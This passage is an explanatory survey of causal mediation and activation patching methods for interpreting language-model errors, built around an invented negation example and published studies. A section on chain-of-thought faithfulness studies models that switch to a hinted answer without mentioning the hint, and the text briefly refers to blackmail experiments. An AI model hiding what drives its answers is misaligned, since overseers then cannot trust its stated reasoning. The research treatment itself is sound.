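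Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, notes that measuring natural effects directly would require testing the same people both with and without treatment. Randomly assigning people to two groups isn't enough, however large the groups are, because nobody observes how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Researchers can't test sequential ignorability directly from data, even in a randomised experiment, so Imai and colleagues consider *sensitivity analysis* essential. The researcher recalculates the effect assuming hidden confounders of different strengths, to find how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion.

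In the invented example, misread negated questions have an error rate 40 points higher than correctly read ones. Suppose that obscure facts raise the error rate by 40 points regardless of the reading, and that 80% of the misread questions but only 30% of the correctly read ones involve obscure facts. Obscurity then accounts for

$$0.40 \times (0.80 - 0.30) = 0.20$$

of the difference, and misreading itself adds only 20 points. If it adds 20 points on every question, the total indirect effect falls from 0.16 to 0.08, and the share from 80% to 40%. The total effect of negation remains 0.20, because both wordings ask about the same facts. What the indirect effect has lost is now part of the direct effect.

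The product would have to reach 0.40 to remove the indirect effect entirely. That would happen if, for example, obscure facts raised the error rate by 50 percentage points and were 80 percentage points more common among the misread questions. Asking about each animal separately would show whether confounding that large is plausible.

This simple version assumes that obscurity and misreading add to the error rate separately. Imai and colleagues developed a sensitivity analysis for linear regression models, and *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* derives limits on how far a hidden confounder could shift estimates of the direct and indirect effects. Neither method can show that there is no hidden confounder, but both let readers judge how much a conclusion depends on assuming there is none.

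### Adding the mediator to a regression

An older and still common approach comes from a 1986 paper by the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny. A researcher uses regression to predict the outcome from the cause, then adds the mediator as a second predictor. If the cause's coefficient shrinks, the researcher concludes that part of the cause's effect passes through the mediator, and often reports the percentage decrease in the coefficient.

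In the invented example, a linear regression on all 600 answers gives negation a coefficient of 0.20. Adding misreading to the regression lowers that coefficient to about 0.06, a drop of 69%, which matches none of the three shares. The regression assumes that misreading does the same harm under both wordings, so it averages the 20-point effect on plain questions and the 40-point effect on negated ones into a single effect of about 35 points. Negated questions get more weight because they split evenly into misread and correctly read ones, so the average is closer to 40. If fewer plain questions were misread, the weights would change, and so would the percentage.

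Including the interaction in the regression would fix this problem, but it would not remove confounding. If the misread questions were harder and misreading did no harm, the table of error rates could look the same. The coefficient would then still fall by 69%, even though none of the effect passed through the misreading.

Imai and colleagues show that Baron and Kenny's method estimates the average indirect effect when sequential ignorability holds and the linear model is correct. The researcher has to justify both conditions, because a smaller coefficient is not evidence for either.

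### Running the nested counterfactual

With a language model, the researcher can test the same unit twice. In the invented example, the researcher runs both versions of every question, finds the 120 that the model misreads only when they are negated, and writes the correct reading into the negated runs. The total indirect effect is the net number of answers corrected (those that go from wrong to right minus those that go from right to wrong) divided by 300. Difficulty can't confound this comparison, and the researcher no longer needs to assume cross-world independence.

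The researcher still has to assume that a reading has the same effect whether the model arrives at it or someone writes it in. Imai and colleagues point out that the notation $Y(x, m)$ already contains this assumption. The assumption can fail for language models, as the blackmail experiments showed.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), was the first paper to use mediation analysis in this way on the internal parts of language models. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with prompts such as "The nurse said that". Their outcome was the probability that the next word is "he" divided by the probability that it is "she". In one example, these probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect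 was $13.1 / 0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6.

The indirect effect through one neuron is the change in the model's output when the prompt keeps "nurse" but the neuron is set to the value it has when the prompt contains "man". The direct effect is the change when the word becomes "man" but the neuron is held at its value for "nurse". Both are nested counterfactuals, and the network computes them for the same sentence.

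Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components that move information between words, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them. Many heads reduced the effect, so 10 strong ones could match the combined result of all 144 even if the other 134 also mattered. The researchers had first dropped sentences with a negative total effect, then the weakest quarter of the rest. This left 87 of 160 sentences and raised the average total effect from about 0.12 to 0.25, so the finding may not hold for sentences where the bias is weak or reversed.

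### When the parts do not add up

The effects of separate components may not add up to their joint effect. Vig and colleagues compared the separate and joint effects of neurons, using the prompts about professions.

| GPT-2 version | Sum of the neurons' separate indirect effects | Effect of changing all neurons together |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
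| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| Extra large | 2.9 | 225.2 |

In the small version, the neurons' separate effects add up to less than 4% of their joint effect, so someone who tested one neuron at a time might conclude that neurons carry almost none of the bias. For the attention heads, the sum of the separate effects differs from the joint effect by at most 11.3%. The heads' direct and indirect effects also add up to roughly the total effect, which suggests little of the kind of interaction that makes the 40% and 80% figures differ in the invented example.

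Everything the model takes from the word "nurse" passes through the neurons at that word, so the joint effect of all neurons equals the total effect by definition. A mediator that includes enough of the network mediates 100% of any effect. A high percentage is therefore informative only when the mediator is small or corresponds to something specific, such as a misreading.

Interpretability researchers have since adopted the indirect effect as a common measure of a component's importance. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the difference in output between a normal run and a run on the same input with the component set to another value. Apart from the sign, this can correspond to either the pure or the total indirect effect. If a component held the invented model's reading of the question, moving its value from the negated run into the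 plain run would change the error rate by 0.08, and moving it from the plain run into the negated run would change it by 0.16. Some researchers instead set the component to zero or to its average over many inputs. The result is then neither the pure nor the total indirect effect, because the value doesn't come from either wording.

These calculations are exact for the activations that the researcher changes through activation patching, but they don't establish whether those activations represent the misreading and nothing else.

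### Does the topic explain which parts produce toxic text?

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) argue in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* that confounding can still mislead researchers who study the inside of a network. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others, so a part of the network that is active whenever the text is about politics could appear responsible for toxicity.

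Two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, continued prompts from a toxicity dataset, and GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The paper then estimated how much of the prompts' effect on toxicity passed through each of the models' MLPs, the blocks that process each word's representation separately. Adjusting for topic spread the estimated effect more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz.

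This matters to developers who hope to remove toxicity by disabling a few components. But Fotouhi and colleagues ran each prompt once, without changing any activations, and reweighted the results so that prompts and topics were no longer associated. This kind of estimate compares different prompts, so topic can confound it. When researchers replace an activation and rerun the same prompt, as Vig and colleagues did, the topic stays the same and can't confound the effect.

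The unadjusted baseline also came from the weighting method, so the experiment does not show that adjustment would change a patching result. A patching result could still reflect topic, because a replacement activation from a prompt on another topic may carry the change of topic as well as the toxicity. Researchers can avoid this by choosing pairs of prompts on the same topic.

The adjustment is also uncertain. Fotouhi and colleagues sorted the prompts into only three topics, whose rates of toxic responses ranged from 6.6% to 8.7% for Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini. Topics this broad may leave much of the confounding in place. The weighting also requires that different prompts could produce the same activations, but a prompt largely determines its activations. Fotouhi and colleagues compressed the prompts and activations to reduce this problem, and they describe the experiments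 as preliminary. Disabling the MLPs they identified and measuring toxicity again would be a more direct test, but they leave it to future work.

### Hints that act through the chain of thought

A chain of thought is easier to use as a mediator than an activation, because researchers can read it and move it from one run to another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses it this way to study hints. In a common test, researchers add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, they call its reasoning unfaithful. In the paper's tests of three small models, the reasoning for at least 80% of the switched answers was unfaithful by this definition.

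The reasoning could still carry part of the hint's effect without mentioning it. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava estimated

$$NDE = E[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad NIE = E[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

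To measure the direct effect, the model gets the hint and the reasoning it wrote without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, it gets no hint, only the reasoning it wrote with the hint.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4B on two of the sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint appeared in the question's metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked both the hinted answer and the correct answers in the preceding examples. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a model can copy an answer directly from metadata but has to work with the subtler squares in its reasoning.

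They conclude that such reasoning is not purely a justification written after the model has settled on an answer. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for an indirect effect. A chain of thought can state its answer, and in the experiment on answer lines described earlier, a model usually followed a stated answer even when it contradicted the reasoning. A model could choose B because of the hint, write a justification for B and then take B from its own text. Moving that text to the question without the hint would raise the probability of B, even though the argument had played no part in the original choice. Removing every statement of the answer from $c_h$ before moving it would help distinguish the effect of the argument from the effect of the stated answer.

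Researchers also can't turn the two estimates directly into a percentage. The estimates correspond to the 0.04 and 0.08 in the invented example, which left 0.08 of the total effect unassigned. A hint and the reasoning it produces may likewise have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. To measure this, researchers also need $p_h(x_h, c_h)$, the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees both.

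Percentages become even harder to interpret when the effects have opposite signs. With metadata hints, the indirect effect for Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, was negative on both question sets it was tested on, meaning that the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely. If a hint had a direct effect of 30 points and an indirect effect of −10, with no interaction, the direct share would be 150% and the indirect share −50%. Reporting the two effects in points would be clearer.

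A language model classified chains of thought by whether they mentioned the hint, and it did so poorly. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all the chains that did. If these figures come from the same sample, about one in eight of the chains it classed as silent mentioned the hint. Some of the indirect effect attributed to silent reasoning may therefore have come from reasoning that mentioned the hint.

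### A percentage the researchers would not call causal

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) could easily have presented a figure in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* as a mediated share. They took some of the weight matrices that control attention and removed the 1% of directions along which these matrices amplify their input most. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 57.8% to 32.7%. Random changes lowered it by only 2.6 points, so the larger drop was not simply a result of disturbing the weights.

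They proposed that the edit made attention less focused, so the models retrieved the wrong information and assigned numbers to the wrong people or objects. In 400 paired examples, a measure of the spread of attention rose by 42%, the share of attention on relevant words fell by 18 points, and assignment errors rose by 21 points. When the researchers added the two attention measures to a regression, the edit's coefficient shrank by 46%.

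Shihab and colleagues call this figure descriptive and attach no causal percentage to either measure. They controlled the edit but not the attention measures, which may share unmeasured causes with the errors. For instance, a difficult problem might both scatter the model's attention and lead it to mix up quantities. The regression would then attribute some of the damage to attention even if restoring attention did not help. The true share could also be larger than 46%, because the two summary measures may miss much of what changed in the model's attention.

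Researchers could measure the indirect effect by running the edited model with the original model's attention patterns from the same problem. The drop in assignment errors would show how much of the increase in those errors passed through attention, provided that the edited model processed the restored patterns normally.

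## Can the error be found and reversed inside the network?

A correct restatement of the question in the chain of thought may do more than correct a misreading, because the model also responds to the restatement's wording. For a more direct test, researchers with access to the model's weights can look for the activations that represent how the model has read the question, change only those, and see whether the answer changes.

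### Moving one activation

Activation patching needs a run that fails and a similar run that succeeds. Suppose the invented model misreads "Which of these animals does not lay eggs?" and picks the hen, but picks the dog, correctly, when it gets the plain version of the question. The researcher then:

1. runs the plain version and stores the activations at every layer and word position;
2. runs the negated version and records how strongly the model favours each option;
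3. runs the negated version again, replaces one activation with the stored one and lets the network compute everything after it as usual;
4. repeats step 3 at other layers and positions.

If $m$ is some measure of the answer, such as the probability of the right option, the share of the failure that a replacement repairs is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{fail}}}{m_{\text{success}} - m_{\text{fail}}}$$

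The two prompts should line up word for word, or the stored activation may belong to a different part of the sentence. Researchers therefore prefer pairs that differ in a single word, as when Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man".

The researcher should also run the experiment in reverse, moving the activation from the failing run into the successful one. Repairing the failing run shows that the correct value is enough to fix it, while spoiling the successful run shows that its answer depended on that value. The two tests can give different results if, for example, two components each hold a copy of the reading. If one correct copy is enough, correcting either repairs the answer, but spoiling either has no effect because the other copy remains. If both copies must be correct, spoiling either one ruins the answer, but correcting only one doesn't repair it.

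In the mediation example, a perfect patch would give each negated question the reading from its plain version, which would correct a net 48 of the 150 wrong answers. The misreading explanation therefore predicts a repair rate of only about a third.

### Does the activation hold the reading or the answer?

Near the end of the network, the activation at the last word position holds the answer the model is about to give. The plain and negated versions have the same right answer, so copying that activation from the version the model gets right into the one it gets wrong corrects the error, whatever caused it.

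An *interchange intervention* can avoid this by taking the activation from a question with a different answer. The researcher might use "Which of these birds does not fly?", which the model reads correctly and answers with the ostrich. If the activation encodes only how the model read the question, the failing run should switch from the hen to the dog, the right answer to its own question. If it encodes the answer, the run should shift toward the ostrich, or toward whichever option is in the ostrich's position.

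The theory behind this test is *causal abstraction*. Researchers write a small causal model of the task with a few named variables, then check whether parts of the network respond to changes as those variables would. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a language model outputs whether a price lies between two bounds. The causal model for this task has one check for each bound, and its answer is yes if the price passes both.

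Suppose the first question asks whether a price of 5 dollars is between 6 and 9, and the second whether it is between 2 and 4. Both answers are no, but the price passes only the upper check in the first question and only the lower check in the second. If the researcher moves the result of the lower check from the second run into the first, the answer should become yes. Copying the second run's answer couldn't produce this change, because that answer was also no.

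A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often replace only the part of an activation that lies along certain directions:

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

The rows of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one, and $Q^{\top}Q$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along them. *Distributed alignment search* finds $Q$ by training it until the network's outputs match the small model's predictions. The share of pairs where they match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

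### Editing the board in Othello and chess

Board games suit these experiments because the rules determine the correct value of every internal variable. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model to continue lists of Othello moves. The training data included 20 million random games but no boards, yet the model's most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer.

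The researchers then changed one square of this internal board while keeping the list of moves the same. They adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output matched the new state, and did the same at each later layer. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the model's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 boards that can arise in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over 1,000 boards that cannot.

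In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) ran a similar experiment on models trained on 16 million human chess games. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The table shows how many of the model's moves were legal.

| Chess model | Edited board, before the edit | Edited board, after | Original board, before | Original board, after |
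|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 99.8% | 81.8% |

Much of the gain on the edited board could come from the model not moving the deleted piece. Moves that are legal on the edited board but illegal on the original one are better evidence that the model's internal board changed. For the larger model, these made up at least 6.6% of the moves after the edit. Karvonen's example is a queen moving to the square where the deleted pawn stood, which avoiding pawn moves would not explain. The edit also made the probe's readings of other pawns less clear, which may explain some of the moves that were still illegal.

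A model doesn't always use a board that probes can read from its activations. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that one-layer Othello models encode the board and play legal moves at least about 95% of the time, but editing the encoded board hardly changes their moves. In an eight-layer model, edits worked in the middle layers but had no effect in the last two, even though probes there read the board with 99.5% accuracy.

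### Do wrong boards cause illegal moves?

The edits show that these models use the board to choose moves. They don't show that a wrong board is what makes a model play an illegal move on its own. A model could represent the board correctly and misapply a rule, or it could follow a habit that ignores the board. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to:

1. collect positions where the model plays an illegal move without any interference;
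2. read the internal board at the layers where edits are known to work, and check whether the move would be legal on that board;
3. correct only the squares that are wrong and see whether the move becomes legal;
4. make edits of the same size to squares that are already right, to see how often any disturbance has this effect;
5. put the same board errors into games where the model plays correctly.

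Othello models make enough natural errors to test this. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability an Othello model gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is far above 0.01% because it includes moves that are not the model's first choice. The paper trains probes to tell illegal moves from legal ones but leaves causal tests to future work.

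A chess experiment by Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, comes closest to the second step in this line of work. They trained 24 models and had each play an opponent that always chose the legal move that made the probe's board least accurate. When the model replied with an illegal move, they checked whether it would have been legal on the probe's board. It would have been in only 2% to 19% of cases for models trained on the largest datasets, compared with 26% to 58% for models trained on the smallest.

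Most illegal moves by the better models were therefore not sensible replies to the wrong board that the probe found, even though the opponent was trying to create wrong boards. But the probe read only the last layer. If these models resemble Hazineh and colleagues' Othello model, they choose their moves from the board in the middle layers, which might have been wrong when the board in the last layer was right. Balogh and Jelasity also didn't correct any boards, so the third step has yet to be done.

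### Giving a failed question a second pass

Researchers have tried to repair natural errors in questions that combine two facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They selected cases where a model could state that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, but failed to complete the combined prompt. Models usually identified Lennon in the early layers and Ono in later ones. In the failed cases, they tended to identify Lennon later, and the researchers suspected that the remaining layers then lacked the knowledge needed for the second step.

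One test, called *back-patching*, takes an activation from a later layer and puts it into an earlier layer at the same word, then lets the model continue. This gives the model more layers to work with. Across six models and two word positions, back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures. The activation came from the failing run, so it couldn't bring in the answer from a successful one.

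However, they counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of the failures would seem repaired. Neighbouring pairs have similar effects, so the real figure would be lower, but the main results include no control to measure it. Researchers could measure it by back-patching activations from unrelated prompts, or avoid the problem by choosing one pair on half of the questions and testing it on the other half.

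The repairs also fit more than one explanation. In the failed cases, Biran and colleagues could still decode the right final answer from the last word position 33% to 65% of the time. Some models may therefore have reached the right answer, Yoko Ono, but then output a competing one. If so, the second pass helped by giving the right answer another chance to be selected.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models take the steps in order. On questions with four steps, they could decode the final answer from Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. They attribute failures to weak recall in the early layers or to the model not extracting what it has recalled, and back-patching could help with either. They did not find this inverted order in two-step questions, the kind Biran and colleagues used, so the original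 explanation may still be right for those.

### Hazards that a probe detects and the model misses

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct language models' errors in medical triage. They gave two models 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen hazardous case scored higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time.

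The researchers tried four ways of changing activations to make the models flag hazards they had missed. The second model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts, and the researchers reset the concepts related to each hazard. For Qwen, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, and raised the features associated with hazards. The other two methods added to Qwen's activations a direction computed from the average difference between detected and missed hazards. The table gives the best main result for each method.

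| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 23, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Resetting random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 hazards and lost 29, so choosing relevant concepts had no visible benefit. The directions did better, but only at high strength. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at the strength used in the last row.

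Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behaviour, which they calculate by subtracting the share of hazards it flagged (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). But these are different quantities, since AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above non-hazards and doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging one.

The probe may also have succeeded partly by detecting the style of the text, which would not help a model decide whether a patient is in danger. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier given only the type of text would reach an AUROC of about 83%.

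Qwen may have detected many of the hazards counted as missed. The researchers counted a hazard as detected if the model's response contained certain keywords, such as those for emergency care. A refined search raised Qwen's share of detected hazards from 45.1% to 72.9%, or about 105 of 144. This suggests that some 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards already had an adequate response, so there was no error to correct. Some of the 19 corrections may likewise have changed only the response's wording.

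The two direction methods add the same average difference to every case, so they also differ from the paired patching described above, although the paper calls one of them activation patching. Detected and missed hazards probably differ in the type of emergency and the clarity of the description, so the average will include much besides the model's decision to act. The table covers only hazardous cases, so a direction that made the model call everything urgent would score well. The experiment is fair evidence that simple steering is a poor repair method, but weak evidence about why the model failed.

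### Skills that work alone and fail together

A repair can work well and still leave the cause of the error unknown. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers taught language models small skills, each stored as a block of 20 learned inputs placed before the prompt. One skill shifts a row of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. Models that performed each skill almost perfectly were right at most 7.6% of the time on average when they had to apply two in one go, but at least 88.2% of the time when they applied them in two separate calls.

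The researchers then transplanted activations from runs in which a skill worked into the failing combined runs. Accuracy rose by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of those 19, the transplant also worked better than a transplant from a run with the wrong skill, so the improvement depended on what the activations contained.

The researchers did not find a common location for the failure. When they fixed one location for each model, the transplant beat every control in only 7 of 39 cases, though here they measured the model's preference for the right first digit and did not rerun the whole answer. Replacing the selected activations with their average did not change the result in any of 32 cases. In a larger model, transplants at single locations met the criterion in one of eight cases, fewer than the four the researchers had required.

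A transplanted activation may already contain all or part of the first skill's result. It would then help the model even if the original problem lay somewhere else. The paper likewise treats restoration as evidence of what the intervention can do and leaves open which pathway the natural failure follows.

### Predicting errors from a causal variable

Finding a variable that the model uses may help predict errors even when nobody can repair them. Huang and colleagues located variables that Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses on ordinary versions of five tasks. They then changed incidental features of the questions, such as the currency or the language of the names, and tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

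The best method tested copies the variable's value from the model's run on the new question into runs that the model is known to answer correctly. If those runs give the outputs the small causal model predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly. The method gave the best predictions in 8 of 10 altered settings. On a task about which of two people received something, with names in another language, its AUROC was 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. It did slightly worse than confidence on ordinary multiple-choice questions covering many academic subjects, where the researchers knew little about how the model finds its answers.

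Some early activations strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values correctly whether or not its final answer is right. In the invented model, an early layer might register the word "not" in all 300 negated questions. Erasing that activation would turn right answers into wrong ones, but the activation would not explain any of the natural errors, which arise later. Before attributing errors to a component, researchers should check that its value is wrong in the runs that fail.

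### Activations that the network never produces

Changing activations can put the network in a state that is *off-distribution*, unlike any that arises when it runs normally. The network's output may then reflect how unusual the state is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often do this, and mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The divergence is harmless if it lies in directions that the rest of the network ignores, but it is a problem if it triggers computations that normally stay inactive.

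One check is to compare edited activations with normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where $a$ is the edited activation and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of normal ones. The distance is large when the edit moves along a direction that normally varies little. By default, the library flags anything above 2, and treats a flagged edit as a problem if it produces at least a tenth of the original difference in output. Taken literally, this threshold is far too strict. For normally distributed activations with 512 dimensions, the typical distance is about 23, so nearly every ordinary activation would exceed it. The rule also treats large effects as suspect in themselves, although a genuine cause would have one. Researchers would do better to set the threshold from the distances of unedited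 activations that they did not use to compute the mean and covariance.

A second check is to make an equally unusual edit where it should have no effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that editing activations in Google's Gemma 3 changed how confident the model said it was. Edits at the next word position moved the activations about as far from normal but had a very different effect on stated confidence, so the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the result. The first position might still be more sensitive to any disturbance. Moving its activation equally far in an unrelated direction would test this.

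Interchange interventions reduce the problem because the replacement activations come from a real run. They don't remove it, because those activations may never occur naturally alongside the rest of the other run's activations.

### A patch that works through a dormant route

Replacing only part of an activation risks changing the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed.

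Suppose an activation has two numbers, $(a, b)$. The first is 1 when the invented model reads a question correctly and 0 when it misreads it, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second affects the answer, but it is always 0. Neither explains the errors. Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, moving the value from a correct run, $(1,0)$, into a misread one, $(0,0)$:

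$$(0,0) + v\,v^{\top}\bigl[(1,0) - (0,0)\bigr] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The patch changed $b$ from 0 to one half, so the answer may change. It used the difference in $a$, which has no effect on the answer, to change $b$, which normally never varies. Replacing the whole activation would have given $(1,0)$ and left the answer unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2, in a task where the model completes a sentence with one of two names. Patching the direction lowered the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole component that contains it raised that preference by 8%, according to figures cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

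This suggests two comparisons. One is to patch the whole component, as in the example. The other is to patch only the part of the direction that affects later layers. In the example that part is the direction $(0,1)$, along which the two runs don't differ, so the effect disappears. A genuine direction should keep most of its effect.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes how common the problem is in practice and argues that such effects can still be meaningful. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component isn't decisive either. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that patching a direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also has a larger effect than patching the whole activation at its location. This can happen legitimately if the rest of the activation has an opposing effect.

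Checking the size of an edit won't expose a dormant route. In the example, the patch moves the activation by about 0.7, less than the distance of 1 between the two real runs. A check that accounts for how much each direction normally varies would expose the route, because $b$ never varies. The risk is greatest when researchers train the direction to produce the output they expect, as in distributed alignment search, because training can pick any route that produces that output.

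Researchers have rarely known for certain which route a patch used. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this by adding artificial routes to a pretrained model. The added routes have no effect on the test prompts until an intervention activates them, so the researchers know which interventions are misleading and can score methods for detecting them.

### When other components compensate

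A patch may also have no effect because the rest of the network undoes it. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc in an Othello model, the layer after the first one they edited changed it back. The list of moves still implied the original board, and later layers could recompute it from activations at earlier moves. The new colour persisted when Li and colleagues repeated the edit at later layers.

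Something similar could happen in the invented model. If a researcher corrects the reading at one layer, later layers can still access the convoluted question and may misread it again. The failed patch would then wrongly suggest that the reading doesn't matter.

Basu and colleagues suggest that their sparse autoencoder edits had no effect because the network compensated for them. This is possible, but they didn't test it, and an edit that was too weak would give the same result. Raising random features had no effect either. Measuring how much the edit changed the activations at each later layer would distinguish the two explanations, since the change should be clear at first and then shrink if the network compensates, but small from the start if the edit is too weak.

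There are three ways to measure compensation or get around it:

- repeat the edit at every later layer, as Li and colleagues did;
- remove the suspected backup components at the same time;
- hold the later components at their values from the unedited run, so that they can't respond, and compare the result with an ordinary patch.

The third method can itself produce an unnatural combination of activations. If a developer wants to know whether correcting one layer would stop the errors, the ordinary patch gives the right figure because it includes the effect of compensation. However, it can understate how much the component normally contributes to the error.

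### Choosing the metric and the replacement value

The same patch can look successful or useless depending on how researchers measure the answer. Suppose the invented model assigns these probabilities to its two leading options on one question.

| Run | Dog (right) | Hen (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | 2% | 90% |
| Patched | 40% | 50% |
| Successful | 90% | 5% |

The patch repairs 43% of the failure when measured by the probability of the right option, and 54% when measured by the *logit difference*, which here is the logarithm of the ratio between the two options' probabilities. The answer itself doesn't change, because the hen is still the most likely choice. The logit difference is useful for finding components that each contribute a little. A claim that an error explains wrong answers has to be tested on the answer itself, or on the share of right answers over repeated runs if the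 model samples its words. *When Skills Fail to Compose* rightly doesn't treat its 7 of 39 cases as a stricter count of its 19 of 30, because the two measure different outcomes.

The replacement value also matters. Researchers can replace an activation with zero or an average, but they sometimes use its value from a run with random noise added to the input. Liu and colleagues used noise this way to find which activations mattered on questions their models had answered correctly. This method can show that an activation matters for correct answers, but it doesn't put a correct value into a failed run.

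Setting a component to its average value can mislead, because the average depends on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose one component in the invented model has the value 0 for an ordinary question and 1 for a negated question that the model reads correctly. In the test, 30% of the questions contain a negation and the model misreads half of those, so the average is 0.15, close to the value for an ordinary question. Setting the component to this average would make the model misread nearly every negated question and leave the ordinary ones almost unchanged. If the test consisted mostly of negated questions that the model reads correctly, the average would be close to 1, and the same procedure would mostly affect the ordinary questions.

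Replacement values further from the original also tend to produce larger interactions with the rest of the network, according to work that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites. Some researchers therefore take the replacement from other real runs, and others search for the value that disturbs the network least. For a claim about errors, the most informative replacement is usually the value from a matched run without the error, because the claim is about what changes when the error is absent.

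## Does training the errors away improve the rest?

Activation patching corrects an error in one run at a time. To test a claim about the whole model, researchers can train it until it rarely makes the errors, then see whether its behaviour changes on other inputs. The invented model got 70 ordinary questions wrong as well as 150 negated ones. If whatever makes it misread "not" also causes errors on ordinary questions, training it to read negations correctly should fix some of those 70.

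### What to compare the trained model with

Almost any further training changes a model, so a higher score afterwards isn't enough. The researcher needs to compare:

- copies of the model trained on negated sentences;
- copies trained for equally long on unrelated material in the same format;
- the original model without further training.

Each kind of training needs several copies of the model with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. Suppose the average results are as follows.

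| Further training | Accuracy on negated questions | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% |
| Unrelated material | 52% | 93% |
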